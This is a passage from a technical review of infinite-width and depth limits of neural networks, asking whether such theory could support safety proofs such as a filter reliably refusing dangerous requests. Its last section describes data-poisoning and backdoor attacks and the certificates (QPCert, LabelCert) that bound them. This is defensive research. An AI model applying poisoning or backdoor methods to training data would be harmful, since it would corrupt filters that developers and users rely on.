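*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) drops the noise and instead requires the neurons to start out spread over all directions. If training stalled at a distribution that isn't optimal, adding neurons in some direction would lower the loss. Because neurons move continuously, a spread that covers all directions at the start still covers them later, so some neurons already point roughly that way. Scaling up a neuron's weights scales up its contribution, so gradient descent would make these neurons grow, and training would not have stalled.

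The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the flow converges, and it gives no rate of convergence. For ReLU networks it needs a modified formula, because the usual one has a discontinuous gradient. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) also notes that only an infinitely wide network can have such a continuous spread of initial weights. In small experiments, however, Chizat and Bach needed few neurons. When they generated the labels with a network of four neurons, training failed with five neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

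Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, give the most optimistic result about finite width. At a fixed time, the random differences between a network of width m and the limit are of order 1/√m, but under certain conditions they shrink to order 1/m as training continues. These conditions include a target function that such a network can represent and a flow that converges. With SGD, the number of examples per step must also grow like m² to reach the 1/m rate, or about a million examples per step at width 1,000, ignoring constants. Their derivations are formal asymptotic arguments, and they leave fully rigorous proofs to later work.

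We can infer little from any of these results about the deep networks that developers use. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's results extend to deeper networks only when the final layer alone becomes very wide. According to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), it "remains poorly understood" whether large networks in general reach a global minimum.

### Scaling rules for deep networks

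The developer of a deep network has to choose how each layer's initial weights and learning rate change with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies all choices in which these quantities are powers of the width. If the learning rate is too large, activations or outputs grow without bound as the network gets wider. If it is too small, the network's function never changes. For every choice in between, either the last hidden layer's features change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

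The maximal update parameterization, μP, lets every layer change as much as possible. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that any larger scaling would make the activations, or their changes, diverge. The table shows how the learning rate and the typical size of the initial weights depend on the width m under μP and under the NTK scaling, for training by SGD, with constants omitted.

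| Weights | Initial size, NTK | Learning rate, NTK | Initial size, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m | 1 |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

When a developer makes a network four times wider, the output weights start at half their previous size under the NTK scaling and at a quarter under μP. The learning rate for the weights between hidden layers falls to a quarter of its previous value under the NTK scaling and stays the same under μP.

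The learning rate of m in the first row compensates for small gradients. Under μP the output weights have a size of about 1/m, so the gradient for each input weight is also about 1/m, and multiplying by m gives a change of about 1. Between hidden layers, each weight changes by only about 1/m, but m weights feed into each neuron and their changes are coordinated, so the neuron's pre-activation still changes by about 1. Under the NTK scaling, the same calculation gives a pre-activation change of about 1/√m.

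Other papers list different exponents for the same method. *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2022) uses a symmetry found by Yang and Hu to show that its rules, though written differently, are equivalent to μP. Under this symmetry, training produces the same function if one moves a power of the width from a weight's initial size into a fixed multiplier on that weight and adjusts the learning rate to match. Optimizers such as Adam require a separate table of exponents because they rescale each step.

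The usual software defaults start the weights at the sizes in the NTK column but apply a single learning rate to all layers. Yang and Hu showed that this learning rate must shrink like 1/m to avoid a blow-up, and that the limit is then a kernel. They confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks, where the largest workable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/m with the default scaling and stayed constant under μP.

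They also calculated the infinite-width μP limit itself for two tasks. One was Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers, and the other was learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples of each. In both, the infinite network did better than the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. In the Word2Vec experiment, the μP limit separated the names of American cities from those of states, while the kernel's representations were essentially random.

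These results show that infinitely wide networks can learn features, which Simon and colleagues call "widely accepted." Some critics of the kernel regime had argued that infinite networks can't be good models of real ones because they don't learn features, but that objection applies only to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu's theorem, however, holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, and it requires a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

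### Dynamical mean-field theory and its cost

In the kernel regime, there is a formula for the trained network's average output, but the feature-learning limit has no such formula for deep networks in general. The limit is still tractable because the neurons in a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution throughout training. Dynamical mean-field theory, which Bordelon and Pehlevan applied to deep networks in 2022, uses this property to replace the millions of weights with two kernels per layer.

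The first is the feature kernel:

Φ(x, t; x′, t′) = average over neurons of (activation at input x and time t) × (activation at input x′ and time t′)

The second kernel is the same average for the gradients, which measure how strongly the output depends on each neuron. Both kernels vary with the random initial weights in a finite network, but not at infinite width.

The equations are hard to solve because the kernels and the movement of a typical neuron determine each other. One way to solve them is to guess the kernels, simulate many sample neurons under that guess, recompute the kernels from those samples, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

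This quickly takes a lot of memory, because each kernel has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of times. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 training steps, each kernel in each layer has a trillion entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The NTK for the same examples has only a million entries. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, each kernel would have 2.5 quadrillion entries.

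The first premise of the safety argument, that the property holds in the limit, is harder to establish for the feature-learning limit than for the kernel limit. Solving the equations numerically gives predictions for the examples used in the calculation, but a safety proof has to cover a whole class of requests. A language model developer also can't solve the equations for the real training data. However, the second premise, that the model is close to the limit, is more plausible for the feature-learning limit.

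### Do networks of different widths agree?

Computing the exact limit is infeasible for realistic tasks, so researchers can train networks of increasing width and check whether they become more alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, training μP networks on images and text, mostly without repeating data. The table shows the approximate width at which the training loss came close to that of the widest networks.

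| Data | Network | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet (about 1 million photographs) | ResNet-18 | 512 | four passes, with random alterations to the images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | four-layer transformer | 4,000 | one pass |

These are ordinary widths. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a width of 12,288.

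Wide networks agreed on more than the loss. For individual test images and hidden words in test sentences, a network's score for the correct answer converged as the width grew. So did the distribution of pre-activations, the similarities between the representations of different images, and the attention patterns in transformers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. On CIFAR-5m, wide networks also shared the fluctuations in the loss caused by large learning rates and small batches.

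The agreement depended on μP. When Vyas and colleagues widened a four-layer convolutional network by the NTK rules instead, it learned more slowly as it got wider and had to be much wider to approach its limit.

#### Where the agreement broke down

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths had the same loss early in training, but the narrower ones had higher loss later. The wider a network was, the longer its loss matched that of the widest. A language model trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text showed the same pattern. A network wide enough for a short run may therefore be too narrow for a long one. Vyas and colleagues stress that they tested agreement only at a fixed training time, and they make no claim about what happens when width and training time grow together, as they do when developers build larger models.

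Part of the late gap came from random initial weights. This part shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and averaging several networks removes it. But on the harder tasks, most of the gap remained after averaging. A single wide network also did better than a group of narrow ones, so a developer can't simulate a very wide model by averaging many small ones.

The size of the late gap also disagreed with theory. Calculations that treat a finite network as a small correction to the mean-field limit predict a loss gap proportional to 1/m. Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss as a constant plus a power of the width. The fits were excellent, but the exponents differed clearly from the predicted −1 and between the two tasks. Doubling the width therefore doesn't reliably halve the gap, and we can't calculate from theory how far a given model is from its limit. The good fits do support the idea that a limit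 exists.

Networks of different widths agreed less when they were trained on repeated data. Over many passes through 200,000 images, wide networks still had similar losses on new images, but their very small losses on the training images differed even at the largest widths tested. On 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, losses on new images also varied greatly with width, and some groups of narrow networks did better than groups of wider ones. Developers often fine-tune on small datasets, sometimes with several passes, so agreement during pretraining is weak evidence about safety training.

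Vyas and colleagues measured agreement on "individual predictions" by the root-mean-square difference between networks over the test set, so a small value does not rule out a large difference on one image. Their ImageNet test set had 1,024 images. If the root-mean-square difference in a score were 0.1, the score for one image could still differ by 3.2, provided the others matched exactly. They also used the widest network they trained as the reference, so they could not detect an error that all the widths share relative to the infinite limit.

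### Learning-rate transfer

The main practical use of μP is choosing the learning rate for large models. A learning rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training fail. Trying many values on a large model would be expensive, but under μP a developer can look for the best value on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

Yang, Hu and others tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by training transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. With the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under μP it hardly changed. In experiments on WikiText-103, Vyas and colleagues found that with the standard scaling, a learning rate that worked for narrow transformers was too high for the widest ones, whose loss stayed flat.

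Simon and colleagues count these scaling rules among the pieces of theory that are already useful for large models, but concede that the theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well. The theorem describes what happens as the width goes to infinity with everything else fixed, but real models have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. A limit also guarantees only that the best learning rate eventually stabilizes as width grows, while transfer is useful only if it stabilizes by the width of a small model.

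Later work has begun to explain this. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) that under μP a few spectral statistics stabilise at modest widths and roughly determine the best settings. Spectral statistics are quantities such as the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, and one example is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction.

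Sharpness matters because it limits the learning rate at which training is stable. For the loss ½kθ², the sharpness is the curvature k, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηk. If k = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves θ at each step, but a learning rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so its magnitude grows without limit. Training on this loss is stable only if η is below 2/k. Vyas and colleagues found similar sharpness across widths on CIFAR-5m, so wide and narrow networks should tolerate similar learning rates there.

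Under this explanation, two networks could have the same best learning rate because they agree in a few directions of high curvature, even if they differ in millions of others. Successful transfer of the learning rate is therefore much weaker evidence for the second premise than a direct comparison of outputs.

### How far the feature-learning limit answers the critics

Experiments suggest that a network can be close to the feature-learning limit without having more neurons than training examples, which most proofs for the kernel regime require. This makes the small widths that Simon and colleagues mention a less serious objection. On CIFAR-5m, networks of width 128 agreed with much wider ones, although there were about 39,000 training images for every unit of width. The feature-learning limit describes such networks far better than the kernel does.

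But this is an observation about particular tasks, and the width needed rose from 128 for the easiest to about 4,000 for the hardest. No theorem gives the width needed for a new task. The bound by Mei and colleagues comes closest, but it applies to one hidden layer and grows exponentially with training time. A developer could support the second premise with such experiments for the early part of a pretraining run on fresh data. For a long run on a hard task, followed by fine-tuning, the published evidence suggests that the differences grow.

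Defenders of the limit can argue that it is useful to science even if finite networks don't match it exactly. Vyas and colleagues note that the qualitative features persist even where the losses differ, and that wider networks mostly perform better. This is a good reason to study feature learning in the limit, and it might help researchers who want to know whether an internal mechanism found in a small model will also exist in a larger one. But a safety argument about a threshold, such as a refusal score above zero, needs quantitative predictions.

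### Loss, learning rate and a single dangerous request

Most of the evidence for agreement across widths concerns the average loss, which can hide errors on rare requests. If requests for help with a biological weapon make up one in a million test examples, raising the loss on them from 1 to 6 adds only 0.000005 to the average. The convergence proofs also concern the global minimum of an average loss.

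The learning rate is an even cruder measure, because it is one number for a whole training run. If it transfers perfectly from a small model to a large one, the developer learns only that the large model will train well, and a model that trains well can still answer dangerous requests.

A more relevant test would be to train models of several widths and compare their refusal scores on specific requests. Suppose the score for one request is 0.10 at width 512, 0.20 at 1,024 and 0.25 at 2,048. The increases halve each time, so the score seems to be approaching about 0.30, and wider models should keep refusing. If the scores were instead 0.30, 0.10 and 0, the same extrapolation would give −0.10. All three models might pass a test that requires a score of at least zero, and their average loss might improve with width, but a wider model would score below zero and comply with the request.

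A developer could do this for thousands of requests with small models that take little compute to train. The results could support a safety case by showing which small-model tests are likely to carry over to the final model. The extrapolation would still be a guess, because the gaps that Vyas and colleagues measured shrank at a different rate on each task. The small models would also need the same fine-tuning as the final model, since refusals come largely from that stage.

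## Depth, data and learning rate

Developers add layers and training data as well as width when they scale up a model, and they use learning rates far above zero. Most of the theorems so far assume that the depth, the number of examples and the training time stay fixed while the width grows. When several of these grow together, the result can depend on which grows fastest.

### Why the order of limits matters

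Suppose each layer of a network multiplies a signal by its own random factor, with an average of 1 and a variance of 5/m, where m is the width. After L layers the signal still averages 1, but the average of its square is

(1 + 5/m)^L

With 100 layers, this number approaches 1 as the width grows, so the signal becomes the same in every network. At a fixed width of 100, it grows without bound as layers are added. If depth and width grow together and stay equal, it approaches e⁵, or about 148, and the signal's standard deviation is then about 12 times its average. The limit therefore depends on whether width or depth goes to infinity first, or both grow together.

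The NTK of a plain feedforward network behaves much like this signal. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied untrained ReLU networks and proved that

average of Θ(x, x)² / (average of Θ(x, x))² ≈ exp(5L/m)

up to constant factors. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces L/m. One layer of width 10 then adds as much randomness as 100 layers of width 1,000.

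Jacot and colleagues' theorem, in which every random draw gives the same kernel, therefore needs a width much larger than the depth, and doubling both brings a network no closer to that condition. Hanin and Nica also calculated that, at a fixed depth, the average relative change in the kernel after the first training step shrinks like 1/m, as the kernel regime requires. If depth, width and the number of input values all grow in proportion, the change doesn't shrink, so the kernel can adapt to the data even at infinite size. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the ratio L/m also sets the size of most finite-width corrections to a network's predictions on new inputs.

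The size of the initial weights matters too. Seleznova and Kutyniok estimated the same ratio of averages from 200 random networks per setting. The ratio stayed close to 1 at every depth when the initial weights were small, but grew exponentially with L/m when they were large. Near the border between the two cases, the randomness was moderate but not negligible.

Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, simulated 10,000 random feedforward networks with 500 layers and recorded one neuron in the last layer. Its values were nearly Gaussian at a width of 10,000, but extreme values were much more common at a width of 500. An estimate based on the Gaussian limit would therefore greatly understate how often the narrower network produces an extreme output.

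### How a very deep kernel loses the data

Taking the width to infinity first avoids the randomness, but it makes the pre-activations of different inputs almost perfectly correlated in deep layers. In an infinitely wide ReLU network with the usual initial weights and no biases, two inputs whose pre-activations have a correlation of 0 in the first layer have a correlation of 0.32 in the second, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. By the hundredth layer it is above 0.99. This happens because ReLU makes all activations positive or zero, which makes those of any two inputs more alike, and each further layer adds to the similarity. Hayou and Yang cite proofs that the correlation approaches 1 both when width goes to infinity before depth and when the two grow in proportion.

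Seleznova and Kutyniok cite a related result by Xiao and colleagues that the NTK becomes independent of the data if depth goes to infinity after width. Apart from the random initial output, a new input affects the prediction only through its kernel values with the training examples, so if those values are the same for every new input, the prediction is too. In this limit, one could easily prove that rewording a request doesn't change its score from a chatbot's filter, but the theorem would be useless because the filter would give a request for a cake recipe the same score as a request for a weapon.

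Theorists can prevent this by changing the nonlinearity as the depth grows, for example to z + ReLU(z)/√L. Hayou and Yang report that the correlation then no longer approaches 1, but the order of the limits still matters. The correlation has a definite value if width goes to infinity first, but it remains random if width and depth grow in proportion, however large the network is.

### Two depth limits for residual networks

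Transformers avoid much of this because they are residual networks. Each block of a residual network adds something to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing the list:

new list = old list + c × (output of the block)

The factor c has to shrink with depth, or the list would grow without bound. The two main choices are 1/L and 1/√L.

Suppose there are 100 blocks, each contributing +1 or −1 at random before multiplication by c. The random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 10 in size. With c = 1/100, the total is about 0.1, and it goes to zero as the depth grows, so an infinitely deep untrained network with this scaling passes its input through unchanged. Training then produces contributions that point in the same direction, and 100 of those add up to 1. The list changes smoothly from block to block, as in a differential equation. With c = 1/√100 = 0.1,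 the random contributions add up to about 1 even before training, and the list follows a random walk through the layers.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the choice of c affects learning. Its simplest example is a block that multiplies its input by two weights in a row. Training should change each block's contribution by about 1/L, so that all L blocks together change the result by about 1. With c = 1/L, each weight has to change by about 1. With c = 1/√L, which is larger, each weight has to change by only about 1/√L. The product of the two weight changes is the nonlinear part of the effect, and with c = 1/√L it is about 1/√L times the size of the linear part, or about 10 per cent at 100 layers. Each block therefore approaches its linearized version as the depth grows.

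This laziness differs from that of the kernel regime. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, points out that each block becomes linear in its weights but the output of the whole network doesn't, because later blocks act on what earlier blocks have changed. The kernel formula therefore doesn't apply in general.

Dey and colleagues compared the scalings in transformers with about 1.5 billion weights, excluding those that convert between words and lists of numbers. The table shows the loss on held-out text (lower is better). The μP column gives results for the width rules with no factor for depth.

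| Shape | μP | 1/√L | 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

The 179-layer model needed 34 per cent less computation to reach a given loss with 1/L scaling than with μP. It averaged 54.3 per cent on a set of standard language tests with 1/L, compared with 50.1 per cent with 1/√L. In separate experiments with 2 to 128 layers, 1/L was the only scaling under which the best learning rate for a shallow model also worked for deep ones. Yang and colleagues had argued earlier that none of these scalings allowed this transfer across depth and that 1/√L worked best in practice.

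Simon and colleagues take these experiments as evidence that the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, but they consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. Anyone making a safety argument still has to choose one limit, and examining one finished model doesn't show which one applies. For example, Dey and colleagues defined their scalings to coincide for a two-layer base model of width 256 and to differ only in how they enlarge it.

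### When the limits commute

Two limits commute if taking them in either order, or together at any relative rate, gives the same result. If the width and depth limits commute, a developer could use a theorem proved by taking width to infinity first and then depth, without worrying about the ratio of depth to width in a real model.

Hayou and Yang proved that width and depth commute in untrained residual networks with the 1/√L scaling, meaning that the covariance between the network's responses to different inputs approaches the same values no matter how width and depth grow. In a follow-up, *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hayou extended the result to other scaling factors but cautioned that it concerns only this covariance and that the effect of training was unclear.

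Training is harder to analyse because it makes the layers depend on each other. Before training, every layer's weights are independent. The first gradient step changes each layer by an amount that depends on the layers before and after it, so the proof for untrained networks no longer works. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, solved the problem for networks without a nonlinearity. They assume the 1/√L scaling, μP for the width, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. After any fixed number of steps, the root-mean-square difference between the output and its limit is at most

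C × (1/√m + 1/√L)

where C depends on the number of steps but not on width or depth.

This kind of bound requires clipping. Without it, the output still approaches the limit with a probability that tends to 1, but its mean square after a single step goes to infinity as the depth grows, at any fixed width. This happens because, in a tiny share of initializations, every layer amplifies the same neuron and the first update is enormous. As a simplified illustration, suppose a network with L layers has an output of 4^L with probability 1/2^L and zero otherwise. With 20 layers, the chance of a nonzero output is about one in a million, but that output is about a trillion. As layers are added, the chance goes to zero while the mean square grows like 8^L.

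This probability is over initial weights, so a developer who drew such a network would probably notice immediately. Many developers also clip gradients. The restriction to linear networks is more serious, because without a nonlinearity the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhang and Hayou tested five nonlinearities, including ReLU, in networks with width-to-depth ratios from 1/2 to 20. After 10 training steps, the outputs for different ratios approached each other as the networks grew. This suggests the theorem could extend to nonlinear networks, but nobody has proved it for this scaling.

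### Error bounds for deep residual networks

For the 1/L scaling there are proofs that include nonlinearities. A residual network has two widths, the length D of the list that passes from block to block and the number of neurons m inside each block. Chizat proved that, for a fixed D and after a fixed number of training steps, the error relative to the infinite limit is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(Lm)

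The second term contains the product of depth and hidden width, so 100 blocks of 100 neurons have the same sampling error as 10 blocks of 1,000. Even with one neuron per block, the network approaches the infinitely wide limit as it gets deeper. With the 1/L scaling, the list hardly changes from one block to the next, so neurons in neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same input and act like neurons in a single wide layer.

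Real models have a large D as well. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a bound for all three dimensions:

error ≤ C × (1/L + √(D/(Lm)) + 1/√D)

leaving out a factor in the last term that depends on the desired confidence. It holds with high probability over the initial weights, for smooth nonlinearities and clipped gradients, and formally extends to transformers. In a feedforward network, more layers make the kernel more random. Here depth appears only in denominators, so more layers bring the network closer to the limit.

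Networks approach the limit slowly as they grow. With the best possible shape, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of weights to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many weights. In experiments, the error in the internal list of numbers shrank at this rate. The error in the output shrank faster, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture a power of −1/5, at which halving the error would still take 32 times as many weights.

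### The shape of a large language model

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, a width D of 16,384 and 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The table compares it with the two transformers from the experiment by Dey and colleagues, who used 20 tokens per weight, or at least 30 billion in total.

| Model | Depth ÷ width | Tokens per unit of width |
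|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.008 | 950 million |
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 0.016 | at least 15 million |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 0.215 | at least 36 million |

Many language models are about 100 times as wide as they are deep, according to Dey and colleagues, who trace the practice to a 2020 study of scaling. If Llama were a plain feedforward network, Hanin and Nica's factor exp(5L/m) would be about 1.04, and the kernel's standard deviation would be about 20 per cent of its average, ignoring constants. For the 179-layer model, the factor would be 2.9 and the standard deviation would be larger than the average. But these models are residual transformers, and Hanin and Nica left residual networks to future work, so the models' ratios of depth to width don't show how close they are to a limit.

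The bound by Chaintron and colleagues is more relevant. They note that the Llama 3 models have three to four neurons per block for every unit of D, which fits their conditions on shape. For the 405B model, the terms in brackets add up to between 0.06 and 0.07, mostly from √(D/(Lm)). The bound would be useful if C were around 1, but in their proof C grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples. Even if C grew only like e^(steps × examples), 10 steps on 10 examples would make it about 10⁴³.

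The real error is probably much smaller than the proof allows. In their experiment, after 15 steps on 10 random examples, constants of 0.8 and 2.5 for the second and third terms fitted the measurements well. Nobody can infer the constant for training on trillions of tokens from that result. The bound also covers only the outputs on the training inputs. The standard rules that Dey and colleagues list for transformers have no depth factor, so a developer would have to check that the model's scaling matches the theorem's before using this bound.

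### Growing data and models together

All of these proofs keep the number of examples fixed while the network grows, so the network eventually has far more neurons than examples. Language models have far more data than width. Llama, for example, was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens per unit of width. In a joint limit, data and model size grow together at a fixed ratio.

Ordinary linear regression shows the difference. With p coefficients, n examples and Gaussian inputs, the average error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise by

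noise variance × p/(n − p − 1)

The excess is about equal to the noise variance with 500 coefficients and 1,000 examples, and also with 500,000 coefficients and a million examples. If the number of examples rises to a million but the number of coefficients stays at 500, the excess falls to 0.05 per cent of the noise variance. Applying a theorem about that last case to a model whose size grows with its data would therefore greatly underestimate the excess.

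Simon and colleagues argue that joint limits are probably necessary to explain how the loss falls as developers scale models efficiently, because efficient scaling increases data in proportion to the number of weights. A network with unlimited weights and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so that limit can't show how the loss depends on model size. For Llama, a joint limit would hold the ratio fixed at about 39 tokens per weight.

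Theorists have worked out many joint limits, but often for random data, and the results describe averages such as test error. Huang and Deng call finite-width and finite-data effects "the key frontier beyond idealized limits". Some evidence suggests that fixed-data theory works outside its assumptions. Dey and colleagues derived their scaling rules for a fixed number of tokens, but the 1/L rule also gave the lowest loss with 20 tokens per weight and, in smaller models, with 200 tokens per weight. This result supports using the theory to choose training settings, but it is weak evidence about individual outputs.

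### Training at the edge of stability

Many proofs also assume gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the loss never rises. As the ½kθ² example showed, training with steps of ordinary size is stable on a simple loss only if the sharpness is below 2/η. Training itself moves the network towards this threshold, so developers can't assume they will stay safely below it.

Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2021) with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. In three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that threshold, a regime called the edge of stability. A lower learning rate only raised the level at which the sharpness stopped rising. The loss kept falling overall, although the simple theory predicts growing oscillations.

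Two adjustable numbers, x and y, are enough to show how this can happen. Let the loss be

½yx² − ½y

The curvature in the x direction is y, and the term −½y represents training's tendency to increase curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If training starts at x = 1 and y = 20, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so x alternates between 1 and −1. Each step also changes y by 0.1 × (½ − ½x²) = 0, so y stays at exactly 20. It would fall if the oscillation were larger and rise if it were smaller. Under gradient flow from the same starting point, x quickly shrinks to zero and no longer limits y, which rises from 20 to about 70 in the time that 1,000 ordinary steps take.

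Damian and colleagues (2022) derived this self-correction for more general losses, using the loss's third derivatives, which measure how the curvature changes as the weights move. According to Simon and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues (2025) then modelled the whole path of training by splitting it into a smooth, time-averaged flow and oscillations in the unstable directions. The smooth part follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. In the example, x² averages 1, so the oscillation adds a penalty of ½y, which cancels the term −½y. The model's quantitative predictions closely matched the training paths of realistic networks for several full-batch optimizers.

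This supports the idea that theory can handle realistic learning rates, but it also means a proof about gradient flow may describe a different path from the one a developer's network takes. The bounds by Chizat and by Chaintron and colleagues allow ordinary step sizes, but their constants grow with the length of training. Developers of language models also compute each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise that the full-batch model leaves out.

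Sharpness doesn't determine what a network computes. Huang and Deng note that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature without changing the function. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 0.1 and 10. If the loss is half the squared error on a single example with input 1 and target 1, the sharpness is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.05, where the threshold is 40, training can settle at the first pair but not at the second.

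The oscillations could matter for a safety threshold. Suppose a request's refusal score in the example with x and y is 0.05 + 0.1x. Its average over time is 0.05, so a proof about the smooth path would imply a refusal. The actual score alternates between 0.15 and −0.05, and a developer who stopped training after an odd number of steps would release a model that complies. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 at the end of training takes x to zero in one step, and the score settles at 0.05. Dey and colleagues lowered their learning rate gradually to zero, which should damp such oscillations in a real model too, although a developer would still have to check the final score.

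## Robustness theorems for wide networks

Real networks often differ from the kernel limit, but because the limit has an exact solution, researchers have computed certificates that a particular prediction would not change if some of the training data were poisoned. For example, a developer might train a chatbot's filter on requests that paid outside workers have labeled as dangerous or harmless, and some of the workers might give wrong labels on purpose. The developer wants a proof that the filter would still refuse a particular request even if up to 20 labels were wrong.

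Poisoning of training data is a realistic threat. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who could have poisoned several widely used web datasets for 60 dollars. In a small dataset of friendships in a karate club, a single wrong label reduced one network's accuracy by 50 per cent.

### Turning the attacker's choice into a solvable problem

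A developer can't retrain the model on every possible poisoned dataset. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. Finding the worst choice means solving two nested problems, because the attacker chooses the data and training then finds the weights for that data. In the kernel regime, an exact solution replaces the training problem.

The certificates use a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues, which covers a loss other than the squared loss. With labels of +1 and −1, this soft-margin loss penalises every training example for which label × score is below 1. It also penalises large output weights, and a setting C determines the balance between the two penalties. An infinitely wide network trained this way computes the same function as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, with the network's NTK as its kernel. The score of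 an input x is

f(x) = α₁y₁Θ(x, x₁) + α₂y₂Θ(x, x₂) + … + αₙyₙΘ(x, xₙ)

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and αᵢ is a number between 0 and C that measures the example's influence. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a few rules fully describe its solutions:

- If label × score is above 1 for a training example, its α is 0.
- If label × score is below 1, its α is C.
- If label × score is exactly 1, its α can be anything from 0 to C.

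The rules can replace the training step in the attacker's problem. Suppose a test input's original score is positive. The attacker then tries to make that score as low as possible, choosing any allowed change to the data and any α values that obey the rules. Researchers can write this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Standard software can then find the lowest score and prove that no lower one is possible. If the lowest score is above zero, no allowed change to the data can alter the prediction, so the prediction is certified.

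### Poisoned inputs and backdoors

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, the first certificate of this kind. It covers attackers who can change the inputs of some examples by up to a fixed distance but cannot change the labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also change the test input.

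Changing the inputs changes the kernel, so the attacker's problem contains products of two continuous unknowns, α and Θ, which a linear program can't represent exactly. Gosch and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds on each kernel value and let the attacker choose any value in between.

This gives the attacker more freedom than a real one has. Suppose a score is Θ₁ − 0.9Θ₂ and both kernel values are 1, so the score is 0.1. If every real change to the data moves both values together, anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the score stays between 0.09 and 0.11. But QPCert also allows Θ₁ = 0.9 with Θ₂ = 1.1, which gives a score of −0.09, so it can't certify this prediction even though no real attack would change it. The predictions it does certify are safe in the infinite-width limit. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with actual attacks, they found a small gap between the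 two for small changes to the data and a larger gap for large changes.

They tested QPCert on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other, using both the links and each item's content. The program uses two 0-or-1 variables per labelled example, and these tasks require few labels. In one experiment with two classes and ten labelled papers in each, QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled paper. A method that allows for arbitrary changes to the altered papers could not certify any predictions in that case.

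### Flipped labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues adapted the method to wrong labels and called the result LabelCert. The infinite-width NTK doesn't depend on the labels, so flipping them doesn't change it. Each remaining product in the attacker's problem includes a quantity with only two possible values, and linear constraints can represent such products exactly. LabelCert is therefore exact, meaning that if it doesn't certify a prediction, some allowed set of wrong labels would change that prediction in the infinitely wide network.

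This simplification is valid only in the kernel regime, because a network that learns features adapts its kernel to the labels. Using a kernel taken after some training doesn't avoid the problem, since the attacker's labels would already have influenced it.

LabelCert can also certify a whole test set at once. Suppose an attacker can flip only one label. One flip could change prediction A and another could change prediction B, but no single flip changes both. Neither prediction is then certified individually, but at least one is guaranteed to stay the same. Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated this collective guarantee for citation data with two classes and 20 labelled papers. The table shows the percentage of 50 test predictions guaranteed to stay the same in a common type of graph network.

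| Wrong labels, out of 20 | Surviving predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 55.6 |
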